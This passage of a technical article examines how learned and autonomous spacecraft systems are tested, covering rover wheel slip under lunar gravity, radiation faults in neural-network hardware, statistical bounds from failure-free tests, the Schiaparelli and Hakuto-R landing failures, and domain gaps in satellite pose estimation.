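Here $c$ is the sand's stickiness, $p$ is the pressure squeezing the grains together, and $\varphi$ is the friction angle, which measures how strongly the grains resist sliding over each other. Both the wheel and the weight of the sand above contribute to $p$. In dry sand with a density of 1,734 kilograms per cubic metre and a friction angle of 42 degrees, the sand's own weight gives it a strength at 10 centimetres depth of about 1,500 pascals on Earth but only about 250 on the Moon, and making the rover lighter does not change this difference.

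Dan Negrut's group at Wisconsin measured the effect by simulating VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for water on the Moon (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A study demonstrating that using gravitational offset to prepare extraterrestrial mobility missions*). They first checked that their simulator agreed with NASA's laboratory tests of a lightened version of the rover on artificial lunar soil. They then simulated the 73-kilogram test rover on Earth and the 440-kilogram rover on the Moon. The results below are for wheel slip, the share of a wheel's turning that does not move the rover forward.

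| Soil | Slope | Test rover on Earth | Full rover on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, friction angle 47.8° | 30° | 42% slip | 85% slip |
| Loose, friction angle 37.8° | 10° | 18% slip | 75% slip |

On the loose soil, the test rover travels 82 centimetres on Earth for each metre its wheels turn, but the real rover travels only 25 centimetres on the Moon, which is 75 percent slip. Hu and colleagues warn that a rover is more likely to dig itself in above 80 percent slip.

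NASA tried to allow for the difference between lunar and Earth gravity by developing artificial soils that resisted a metal cone about as much as lunar soil resisted the Apollo astronauts' probes. But these soils have roughly the same density and friction angle as lunar soil, so Earth's gravity makes them stronger. The Wisconsin group's 2024 preprint, *Using physics-based simulation towards eliminating empiricism in extraterrestrial terramechanics applications*, says that low-gravity experiments "debunked" the idea that equal cone resistance means equal traction. The 2025 version says only that the idea has been called into question.

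Hu and colleagues recommend testing the rover at its full mass. The rover is six times as heavy on Earth as on the Moon, but the sand is also about six times as strong, so the wheels should slip by the same amount. Scaling laws that other researchers have checked in parabolic flights can convert the rover's speed between Earth and the Moon. For the same rover on the same soil, $g/(L\omega^2)$ must be the same in both places, where $L$ is the wheel's radius and $\omega$ its turning speed, so the wheels must turn $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times faster on Earth. In the simulations, one rover climbed a 15-degree slope at 12.5 centimetres per second on Earth and 5 centimetres per second on the Moon, close to the predicted ratio.

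Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared the lunar results with a rover on the Moon. The results' agreement with the scaling laws is good evidence that the simulator handles a change of gravity consistently, but it does not show that the simulated soil behaves like the soil at a landing site. Stephan Ulamec of the German Aerospace Center told Aerospace America that "we usually know very little about the properties until we get there." The scaling laws also cover only steady driving and don't describe how the front wheels disturb the ground that the rear wheels then cross.

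This error is a particular problem for a learned driving controller, because one tested only on a lightened rover may never encounter the heavy slip it would meet on the Moon. The Wisconsin simulator could provide those conditions, but it needs 30 to 150 seconds of computing for each second of driving, so it is much better suited to testing a controller than to training one.

### Vacuum chambers and particle beams

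A vacuum chamber removes the air while heaters and cold walls reproduce the temperatures of space. Without air to carry heat away, a processor can run hotter, and many processors slow down when they overheat. A network's commands would then be correct but late. Engineers can detect this delay by running the network at its full rate during the test, but not by only checking that the computer survives.

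Radiation can change commands, because a charged particle passing through a chip knocks electrons loose and can flip stored bits. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about $1.7\times10^{38}$. A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later calculation until the computer reloads the weight, but one in an intermediate value usually affects only the calculation in progress.

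Bit flips are rare most of the time. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), on a fault-tolerant neural-network chip for satellites, cites about $5\times10^{-10}$ flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit. At that rate, the 4,096 weights between the two inner layers of the Astrobee network would have about one flip every 40 years, assuming 32 bits per weight. But the paper also cites a rate of up to $10^{-2}$ in geostationary orbit during extreme solar storms, which would cause up to about 1,300 flips a day in the same weights.

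One way to measure how bit flips from radiation affect a neural network is fault injection. Engineers flip bits deliberately and compare the network's answers with the correct ones. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) describes a typical method, which simulates the chip and flips one randomly chosen storage cell at a random moment in each calculation. Injecting one flip at a time is realistic because, at the rate estimated for geostationary orbit, a chip with 10,000 such cells would have about one flip a year. But each test covers only a single calculation, so the method can miss a fault that persists from one input to the next.

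Engineers can also put a real chip in a particle beam, which can cause in an hour faults that might take years to appear in orbit. Some teams use neutrons, although most of the radiation in space consists of protons and heavier ions. *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor* (2021) defends this choice by arguing that the source of a bit flip doesn't matter when studying how the device responds. That is reasonable for learning what a flip does, but this kind of test doesn't measure how often flips will happen in orbit.

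It is also hard to tell which part of the computer a fault came from in beam tests. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reduced this problem by running a network on a chip that stores its circuit layout in radiation-resistant memory, so that bit flips would occur in the network's own stored values. Beam tests of neural networks are still uncommon. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found that 15 discussed radiation, but only one research group had tested its design in a beam and reported a failure rate.

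In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial computer board without radiation protection in a proton beam in Poland. A neural network on the board sorted ten small photographs into classes such as dog, ship and truck, repeatedly and in blocks of 100. The board stopped working seven times. Restarting a program fixed two failures, four needed a reboot or reset, and the last ended after the team had switched off the beam and cut the board's power.

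On two other occasions, the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten photographs showed a bird. Meanwhile, the program stayed active, answers arrived at the normal rate, the system log recorded no related error and the power readings were normal. The memory had passed a test just before the block, but the test covered only 0.5 percent of it. The wrong answers ended when the computer reloaded the network on schedule, so nobody knows how long they would have continued.

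A steering network with the same fault might keep sending one thrust command wherever the spacecraft was, and monitors that check only whether the computer is running would not catch it. This is the test's most important finding, and it holds even though nine events are too few for firm conclusions about rates or causes. All nine began under a wide beam that also hit the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none began under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. That suggests a problem outside the processor, but the team ran the wide-beam tests last, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

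### What separate tests cannot combine

Memon and colleagues ran their board in room-temperature air on ten fixed photographs, and its outputs did not control anything. Dunlap and colleagues used a moving vehicle with live feedback, but did not expose the computer running the network to radiation. Neither test could show how 39 wrong commands in a row would affect a satellite close to another satellite.

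Conditions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a satellite's controller might tolerate noisy position data on a granite table, and its processor might slow down slightly in a hot vacuum chamber. Each result might be acceptable, but in orbit the slower processor would delay each position correction, so the satellite would drift further. The larger corrections could then use up the fuel or cause a collision.

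Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Six conditions that can each be normal or bad make 64 combinations, and no facility can produce most of them. Engineers can instead measure each effect separately and put the results into a simulator, for example by freezing the network's output for a second during a simulated docking. This can reveal dangerous combinations cheaply, but the simulator will include only the interactions that engineers program into it.

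## What a number of successful tests can show

A test campaign usually ends with a count, such as ten docking runs and no failures. Statistics can turn that count into an upper limit on the system's failure rate. But the limit stays uncomfortably high until there are a great many tests, and it means little if the test conditions differ from those of the mission.

### A run of tests without a failure

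Suppose a system fails each test with the same probability $p$, and no test affects the next. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually reject any value of $p$ that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the 95 percent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

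For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The bound is about 31 percent after eight successful tests, 26 percent after ten and 0.1 percent after 3,000. These test counts are realistic. Before their satellite flight, Hobbs and colleagues ran eight tests with control hardware, ten on the flight processor and thousands in a simple simulation.

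A system with a bound of 31 percent may fail far less often than that, but eight tests are too few to show it. A system that fails a quarter of the time would still pass eight tests in a row one time in ten. If the system fails one of the eight tests, the bound rises to about 47 percent.

The formula also assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from the mission's conditions. Repeating an identical simulated run eight times with a fixed network therefore counts as one test, and eight runs in easy conditions are weak evidence about hard ones. If engineers change the software after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier successes came from a different program. Hobbs and colleagues revised their controller between tests, so even the counts of eight and ten overstate how many tests the version that flew had passed.

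### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Showing that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time takes 299 tests without a failure. Life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, must meet much stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates how much testing it would take to show that software meets them. It considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is about one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

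Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as testers removed faults. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

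The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would hardly ever fail on the same input. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained in the same simulator have even more in common than two programs written from the same specification, so multiplying their failure rates would be very hard to justify.

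Systems that handle inputs less often are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 114 years of testing with 10,000 copies fall to 1.3 years with one copy. A planner that produces one route a day could therefore be much better suited to mass testing than a controller that fires thrusters ten times a second. But a person or another program has to judge whether each answer was right, and that can take far longer than producing it.

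Later work on software reliability is no more optimistic. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

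A robot with nobody aboard may not need a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so a weaker claim may be enough. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 299 successful tests with no failures. That is easy in simulation, expensive with hardware, and impossible in real flights for a Mars lander that flies once. In practice, most of the tests have to be simulated.

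### Finding a rare failure and estimating how often it happens

Engineers usually run many simulated tests by random testing, also called Monte Carlo testing. They decide how likely the different values of each condition are, such as wind speed or sensor error. For each run, the computer draws a value for every condition, simulates the mission and records whether it failed. The share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure probability in the simulator.

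Random testing works badly for rare failures because nearly all the runs are uneventful. Suppose a lander meets a strong gust on one descent in 1,000, and crashes in one in ten of those descents but never otherwise. Its probability of crashing is 1 in 10,000 per descent. A campaign of 1,000 random runs would contain about one strong gust and have roughly a 90 percent chance of finding no crash.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. If $P(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability used in the test, the estimate is

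$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. In the example, engineers could put a strong gust into half of the 1,000 runs. About 50 would crash. Each crash would count as only $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ of a failure, because strong gusts are 500 times as common in the test as in reality. The estimate is then $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000, as it should be. Random testing would need more than 500,000 runs to be equally precise.

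The method depends on engineers knowing which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. If strong gusts are ten times as common as the engineers believe, the estimate will be ten times too low. A failure with an unexpected cause may not show up at all.

Adaptive stress testing is more useful when nobody knows where the danger lies. A second program controls the disturbances and learns to make the system fail:

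1. At each moment of a simulated run, the search program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust or a false sensor reading.
2. The simulator calculates how the system responds, and the search program chooses the next disturbance.
3. At the end, the run receives a score, $\sum_t \log P(x_t)$, minus a penalty if the system did not fail. The penalty is smaller if the system came close to failing.
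4. The search program uses the scores to choose more damaging or more probable disturbances in the next run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the failures found, the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances scores highest. Reinforcement learning can carry out the search. Hobbs and colleagues searched for failures this way and by testing chosen combinations of conditions. They recommend adaptive stress testing for simple simulations, where each run takes little computing time.

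When the search finds a failure, engineers can study it and often fix it, but they don't learn how often it would happen. If 40 of 100 searched runs end in a crash, that mostly reflects how good the search program is at causing crashes. A search that finds nothing doesn't justify the $3/n$ bound either, because its runs are not random draws from the mission's conditions. Once the search has found a failure, a team can estimate its frequency by using importance sampling around it.

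### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods measure failure in the simulator, and reality may differ. Mathematicians can express the difference as the total variation distance, the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any event $A$:

$$\delta = \max_A \left|P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{sim}}(A)\right|$$

Failure is one such event, so its real probability can exceed its simulated probability by at most $\delta$. After $n$ simulated runs without a failure, the 95 percent bound becomes

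$$p_{\text{real}} \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} + \delta$$

The table shows the effect of a $\delta$ of 2 percent.

| Simulated runs without a failure | Bound if the simulator is perfect | Bound if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

Going from 3,000 runs to 3 million lowers the bound by only a tenth of a percentage point, and no number of runs can bring it below 2 percent. At that stage, improving the model helps much more than adding runs.

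Simulation cannot measure $\delta$, because $\delta$ compares simulated with real behaviour and each new run provides data only on simulated behaviour. Agreement with a second simulator doesn't measure $\delta$ either, because both simulators can share an error.

The definition of $\delta$ also causes a problem. If $A$ can be any event, however finely described, tiny differences make $\delta$ very large. A simulator that always places a satellite a hundredth of a degree too far left never reproduces the real motion exactly, so $\delta$ is 100 percent, although the error is harmless. Engineers can avoid this by comparing only broad outcomes. But if they go as far as comparing only success and failure, they need the real failure probability to calculate $\delta$, and that is what they were trying to find. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why extra runs stop helping than for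 producing a number for a safety argument.

A few flights can show that a simulator is wrong much more easily than they can show that it is right. Suppose a simulated satellite never overshoots its target by more than 5 degrees. One real overshoot of 20 degrees would discredit the model. Ten flights without a large overshoot, however, only show with 95 percent confidence that large overshoots happen on less than 26 percent of flights. Lowering that limit to 2 percent would take 149 flights. A team with 149 successful flights could put the same 2 percent limit on the failure rate without using a simulator.

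Flights are still useful because they produce detailed measurements as well as a pass or fail result. For example, Hobbs and colleagues could allow for their model's usual error of up to 5 degrees by keeping the sensor at least 50 degrees from the Sun in simulation, instead of the required 45. They would need a larger margin after big turns, when the model was least accurate. This seems more practical than estimating $\delta$, but it assumes that the error is no larger in conditions the satellite has not yet encountered.

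Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. Their data support this for one satellite making the manoeuvres they tested. A flight can yield thousands of readings, but these all come from the same hardware and the same starting state, so they are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent tests. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they say that tests before flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the expected range of performance.

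### Two landers that met untested conditions

Modeling errors have already destroyed spacecraft. Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in 2016 and Hakuto-R Mission 1 crashed on the Moon in 2023, largely because of wrong assumptions their builders made when designing and testing the landers' conventional software. A learned component can be even more vulnerable to such assumptions, because the same simulator is often used to both train and test it.

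The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing before a later Mars mission. Its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached its measurement limit and raised a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. *ExoMars 2016*, the report of the official inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), puts the resulting error at about 165 degrees, which meant the software's estimate had the lander almost upside down.

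The swinging soon died away, but the error remained. When the radar began measuring the distance to the ground, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt to calculate the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the calculated altitude was negative. A check detected that the radar and the estimated motion disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible, and no check rejected an altitude below ground level. The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, and fell from 3.7 kilometres, hitting the ground at about 150 metres per second.

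The team believed the warning flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, for example, holding a reading for that long adds only about 2 degrees. The real flag lasted much longer, and nobody had tested the sensor at its limit after the supplier delivered it. The hardware tests could not have revealed the problem, because engineers used the sensor on the test bench only to check its electrical connections and the signs of its readings, and left it out of the closed-loop steering tests.

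The parachute model was also wrong. A parachute that opens at supersonic speed can widen and narrow rapidly, which jerks the lander about. Both the simulator of the whole descent and the test bench left this out, so their results could agree and still be wrong. Tolker-Nielsen reports that a more detailed model at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later produced many random runs in which the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit. Both teams used Monte Carlo testing but reached very different conclusions because their parachute models differed.

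ESA's own random runs before the flight had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody followed this up with a test of the worst combination of conditions. The inquiry recommends running such a test in future, by finding the values that matter most and setting them all to their expected extremes at once. Because the test does not depend on how likely the combination is, it can expose a danger that random runs rarely sample. The model must still include the relevant effect.

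More physical testing would not necessarily have helped. The team had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but the inquiry concluded that this test would not have revealed the problem. It would have taken place below the speed of sound, where the parachute behaves more gently.

Tolker-Nielsen adds that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other faults would probably never have been found. ESA's director general, Jan Woerner, made a similar point in *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. A successful landing would have counted as evidence for the design even though the parachute model was wrong and the software accepted impossible altitudes. This is a good reason to examine measurements from successful tests as closely as those from failures.

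The Japanese company ispace's Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander passed over the rim of Atlas Crater on the way to its landing site inside, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres. Its laser rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in altitude, but the reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software rejected the rangefinder's data from then on. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) reports that the lander was still about 5 kilometres up when its estimated altitude reached zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

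ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told SpaceNews that the rule that rejected the data was meant to protect the lander if a sensor broke. The designers had assumed that a large, sudden disagreement meant a faulty sensor. That assumption would have been more reasonable at the original landing site, a plain with few craters. ispace moved the site after the main design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route.

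On both landers, the altitude sensor was working and the software's estimate was wrong, yet the checks were designed to treat the sensor as the likely source of error. Schiaparelli's software eventually used the radar but combined its readings with an incorrect orientation estimate, while Hakuto-R's ignored the rangefinder. For Hakuto-R, one simulated descent over an accurate map of the crater rim would probably have exposed the fault, which millions of simulated descents over the original plain would probably have missed.

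## Learned vision in unfamiliar scenes

Engineers can test a steering network like Astrobee's by varying each of its few inputs across the expected range. A single greyscale image from the camera discussed below gives a vision network 2.3 million brightness values, and a change of lighting can alter most of them at once. Engineers therefore depend on the training images resembling what the camera will record in space, but they have very few real images for comparison.

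### From an image to a position and orientation

Many networks that estimate another spacecraft's pose follow a method that Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, trace to two teams in a 2019 competition:

1. A detector finds the satellite and crops the image around it, so that a distant satellite keeps its detail when the software shrinks the image.
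2. A second network locates known points on the satellite, such as corners and antennas. In many versions it produces a heatmap for each point, a grid of values that is highest where the point probably is.
3. A geometric solver finds the pose that best explains where the points appear.

The solver minimises the distance between the points the network marked and the points a camera would record:

$$(\hat R,\hat t)=\arg\min_{R,t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert u_i-\pi(RX_i+t)\right\rVert^2$$

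Here $u_i$ is the marked location of point $i$ in the image, and $X_i$ is its known location on a 3D model of the satellite. $R$ is the satellite's orientation, $t$ is its position, and $\pi$ projects a 3D point into the image. The solver is ordinary geometry, so most of the error comes from misplaced points.

Small errors in locating points on the satellite do little harm. With the camera from the main laboratory test, a one-pixel error shifts a point 10 metres away by about 3 millimetres sideways. Distance estimates are less accurate because they depend on how large the satellite looks. A satellite half a metre wide covers about 150 pixels at 10 metres, so a one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 7 centimetres. Confusing one point with another is much worse, because on a nearly symmetrical satellite, a network that mixes up left and right can produce a mirrored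 pose, which may be wrong by far more than 30 degrees.

Spacecraft rarely fly close to each other, so engineers train vision networks mostly on computer-generated images. Real images differ in ways that are hard to simulate. Shadows can blend into the black sky and hide part of a satellite's outline, and glare can hide its edges. Earth in the background adds bright clouds and coastlines that a network may mistake for parts of the satellite. Park and D'Amico add that cameras and satellites degrade in space, which is difficult to model before a mission. A lander's engine can also kick up dust that completely hides the surface.

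### Measuring the gap with SPEED+

Park, Märtens and colleagues (2021) created the *SPEED+* dataset to measure how much these differences matter. It contains 59,960 synthetic images of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA formation-flying mission, and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale model. In a laboratory at Stanford University, one robot arm held the model and another moved the camera. Tracking cameras and the arms' sensors gave the true pose to within millimetres and a fraction of a degree at close range.

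The team used light boxes to imitate the soft light that Earth reflects onto a satellite, and an arc lamp to imitate direct sunlight. The resulting sets are called lightbox, with 6,740 photographs, and sunlamp, with 2,791.

A network called KRN, trained only on synthetic images, had an average orientation error of 3.7 degrees on new synthetic images. Its error was 44.5 degrees on the lightbox photographs and 81.0 degrees on the sunlamp ones. Random guessing would give an average error of about 127 degrees.

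Park and colleagues then trained the same network on some of the laboratory photographs and tested it on the rest. Its error fell to 6.2 degrees on lightbox and 5.3 on sunlamp. The photographs therefore contained enough information to find the pose, and most of the original error came from training on the wrong kind of image.

The photographs are still easier than real images from space in some respects. Park and colleagues replaced the laboratory background in the lightbox photographs with stars or weather-satellite pictures of Earth, so the camera never photographed the target in front of a real, bright Earth. They also discarded 209 of the 3,000 sunlamp photographs because the editing had failed or the glare was too strong for a person to estimate the pose even roughly. A spacecraft would have to deal with such glare. ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) calls the laboratory photographs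 a "weaker surrogate" for images taken in space.

### The 2021 competition and the results since

ESA and Stanford used SPEED+ for a competition that ran from October 2021 to March 2022. According to *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021*, 36 teams took part. An earlier competition in 2019 ranked teams on synthetic images. ESA's Dario Izzo explains in the agency's *Satellite models to strike a pose for competing AIs* that the poses in the 2019 competition were too limited to show how well the methods would work in the real world.

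The score for each image added the orientation error $\theta$, in radians, to the position error as a fraction of the distance:

$$E=\theta+\frac{\lVert\hat t-t\rVert}{\lVert t\rVert}$$

The winning lightbox entry had an orientation error of 3.2 degrees and a position error of 1.8 percent, for a combined score of 0.073. *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Pauly et al., 2023) reports that the best scores on laboratory photographs were still about ten times worse than the best 2019 scores on synthetic images.

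Errors have since fallen substantially. The lowest in the table below are from *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026), which adapted a large general-purpose vision network with 840 million weights.

| Network | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error | Laboratory photographs used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRN, 2021 baseline | 44.53° | 80.95° | No |
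| HigherHRNet, 2021 baseline | 34.71° | 47.75° | No |
| TangoUnchained, lightbox winner | 3.19° | 4.30° | Yes, without labels |
| lava1302, sunlamp winner | 6.66° | 2.73° | Yes, without labels |
| EagerNet, 2023 | 1.75° | 2.66° | No |
| Church and Nikolian, 2026 | 1.17° | 1.56° | No |

The comparison is not entirely fair. Church and Nikolian cropped each photograph using the satellite's true position, as Park and colleagues had done for their baselines, whereas EagerNet and the competition entries had to find the satellite first. Church and Nikolian also chose some of their settings using the test photographs. As a check, they chose settings on half of the photographs and tested on the other half, which gave similar errors of 1.22 and 1.52 degrees. But both halves show the same model under the same lamps, so this cannot show whether the network depends on something peculiar to the laboratory.

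The average also doesn't show rare, large mistakes. Church and Nikolian's best system failed on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, many of them nearly black or full of glare. Many of its estimates in these cases were off by more than 30 degrees, often with the satellite mirrored. At one image a second, the system would fail about every 12 minutes if failures were evenly spread. In orbit they would probably come in runs, because the light changes slowly. A navigation filter, which combines successive estimates with a model of the spacecraft's motion, can reject one wildly wrong estimate much more easily than twenty similar ones.

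Higher accuracy also takes more computing time. The best system runs three networks on four rotated copies of each image. On the small computer that Church and Nikolian tested, this would take about 1.5 seconds per image at 32 watts, or about 5 seconds at 11 watts. A satellite tumbling at 2 degrees per second would turn 3 degrees in 1.5 seconds, twice the system's average error, so the navigation software would have to correct for the delay. A single network run once per image takes 0.13 seconds at 32 watts, with an average error of about 1.4 degrees on lightbox and 1.8 on sunlamp.

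### How engineers try to close the gap

In image randomisation, a form of domain randomisation, engineers vary the brightness, blur, noise and background of the training images, hoping that a real image will look like one more variation. Style augmentation goes further by giving the satellite random textures. It reduced KRN's error from 44.5 to 36.1 degrees on lightbox and from 81.0 to 62.9 degrees on sunlamp, but these errors were still far too high for the estimates to be useful.

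Changing a flat image can also produce effects that no real object would show. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) avoids this with a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density at every point of a scene from a set of images and can then draw the satellite from new angles. The method randomises only the part of the network that controls colour and light. This changes the satellite's appearance but not its shape, so the pose labels remain correct.

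The method was tested on SPNv2, a network that learns to estimate a satellite's pose and outline together. With 48,000 synthetic training images, randomising the appearance reduced the orientation error from 8.9 to 6.8 degrees on lightbox and from 14.6 to 9.0 degrees on sunlamp. The position error fell on sunlamp but rose slightly on lightbox, from 23.0 to 24.4 centimetres.

Legrand and colleagues also started from only 400 laboratory photographs of a simulated approach. A network trained directly on these had an error of roughly 80 degrees. With 48,000 generated views and randomised appearance, the error fell to 4.8 degrees on lightbox and 9.0 on sunlamp. These results are impressive for so few photographs, but the photographs came from the same laboratory as the test images and showed the same kind of model. The paper's claim of better robustness to "real on-orbit conditions" goes beyond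 this evidence, since all the tests used laboratory photographs.

A different approach makes synthetic images look more like real ones. In *Improving satellite pose estimation across domain gap with generative adversarial networks*, Lotti did this with two competing networks, one that alters the synthetic images and one that tries to tell them from real ones. The method needs real images to imitate. If those show the satellite only in soft light, the altered images may not prepare a pose estimation network for glare.

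Both competition winners used adaptation, which means training on images from the new setting without the correct answers. In one common form, the network estimates the pose in each unlabelled image, the software keeps the estimates that seem reliable, and training continues as if these "pseudo-labels" were correct. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes an entry that used this method and came second in both categories. However, if the network estimates a mirrored pose with high confidence, training on that pseudo-label can reinforce the error.

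Competition teams could download the test photographs months before the deadline, but a real mission usually gets close images of its target only when it arrives. Park and D'Amico therefore propose continuing to train the network in orbit, using the navigation filter's estimates as labels. The filter is steadier than the network alone, and the method worked well on laboratory photographs. But the filter has to settle on a good estimate first, and it gets its measurements from the network it is supposed to correct. Retraining also changes the network, so ground tests of the old version no longer apply directly.

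Randomisation avoids that problem because the network stays fixed after launch. But Park and D'Amico acknowledge that it is difficult to give any assurance that a network trained this way will work on images from space.

### The few tests on images from space

Park and colleagues tested KRN on 25 flight images of the Tango satellite. Its average orientation error was 86.0 degrees after ordinary synthetic training and 20.6 degrees after training with style augmentation, but its position error grew from 2.6 to 4.1 metres.

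They concluded that the laboratory photographs are a workable substitute for flight images, because KRN's scores had similar distributions on both after ordinary training. This is less convincing given that style augmentation reduced the orientation error by 76 percent on flight images but by only 19 percent on lightbox and 22 percent on sunlamp. With 25 flight images, chance could explain some of the difference, but the photographs poorly predicted how much the augmentation would help. The errors after ordinary training were also very large on both sets, so their similarity doesn't show that a network with an error of 1 or 2 degrees in the laboratory would be equally accurate in orbit.

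*A Monocular Pose Estimation Case Study* (Price, 2021) applied a network to noisy images of a small rover that Japan's Hayabusa2 probe released near the asteroid Ryugu. From the network's output, Price estimated the rover's speed at 0.1934 metres per second, close to the Japanese space agency's figure of 0.1924. This is a good result on real images, but it shows only that the estimated positions were about right and does not test the estimated orientation.

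More recent missions have used cameras to approach other spacecraft, but the question remains open for learned pose estimation. *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space* (Bergin, 2025) reports that a spacecraft using a single camera flew itself to within about 1,250 metres of another. Bergin describes the software only as computer vision, so it may not be learned. It also estimated the target's relative position, which is easier than estimating its orientation.

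In July 2026, the company Infinite Orbits was still preparing a learned pose estimator for a demonstration in low Earth orbit. *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) describes how the company adjusted its simulator until the images closely resembled photographs from its own laboratory, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. Only flight images can show whether the laboratory matches conditions in orbit.

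Research on unfamiliar satellites is at an earlier stage. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) tests a complete navigation system on synthetic images with no sensor noise, no Earth in the background and a target that is always sunlit. The paper lists these conditions among its limitations and notes that no formal calibration against flight images is available.

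### Why a terrain label is not a measure of soil strength

A terrain classifier scores every class of ground for each pixel in an image and chooses the class with the highest score. *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) describes MAARS, a set of machine-learning programs from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) meant to run aboard a rover and make it safer and more productive.

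Rovers have sent back many images of Mars, so training images are less scarce than for satellites, but people have to label them. JPL released the AI4Mars dataset in 2021, with about 326,000 labels on 35,000 images from the Curiosity, Opportunity and Spirit rovers. About ten volunteers labelled each image, marking areas of soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks. Rover planners and scientists labelled a smaller test set, which left out pixels where they disagreed. A network trained on the volunteers' labels matched the experts' labels on more than 96 percent of the remaining pixels.

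Overall accuracy can hide a dangerous weakness. If big rocks covered 4 percent of the ground, a classifier that never marked one could still score 96 percent. Researchers therefore also calculate the intersection over union for each class:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

For big rocks, $TP$ counts the pixels correctly marked as rock, $FP$ those wrongly marked as rock, and $FN$ the rock pixels the classifier missed. A classifier that marks no pixels as rock scores zero.

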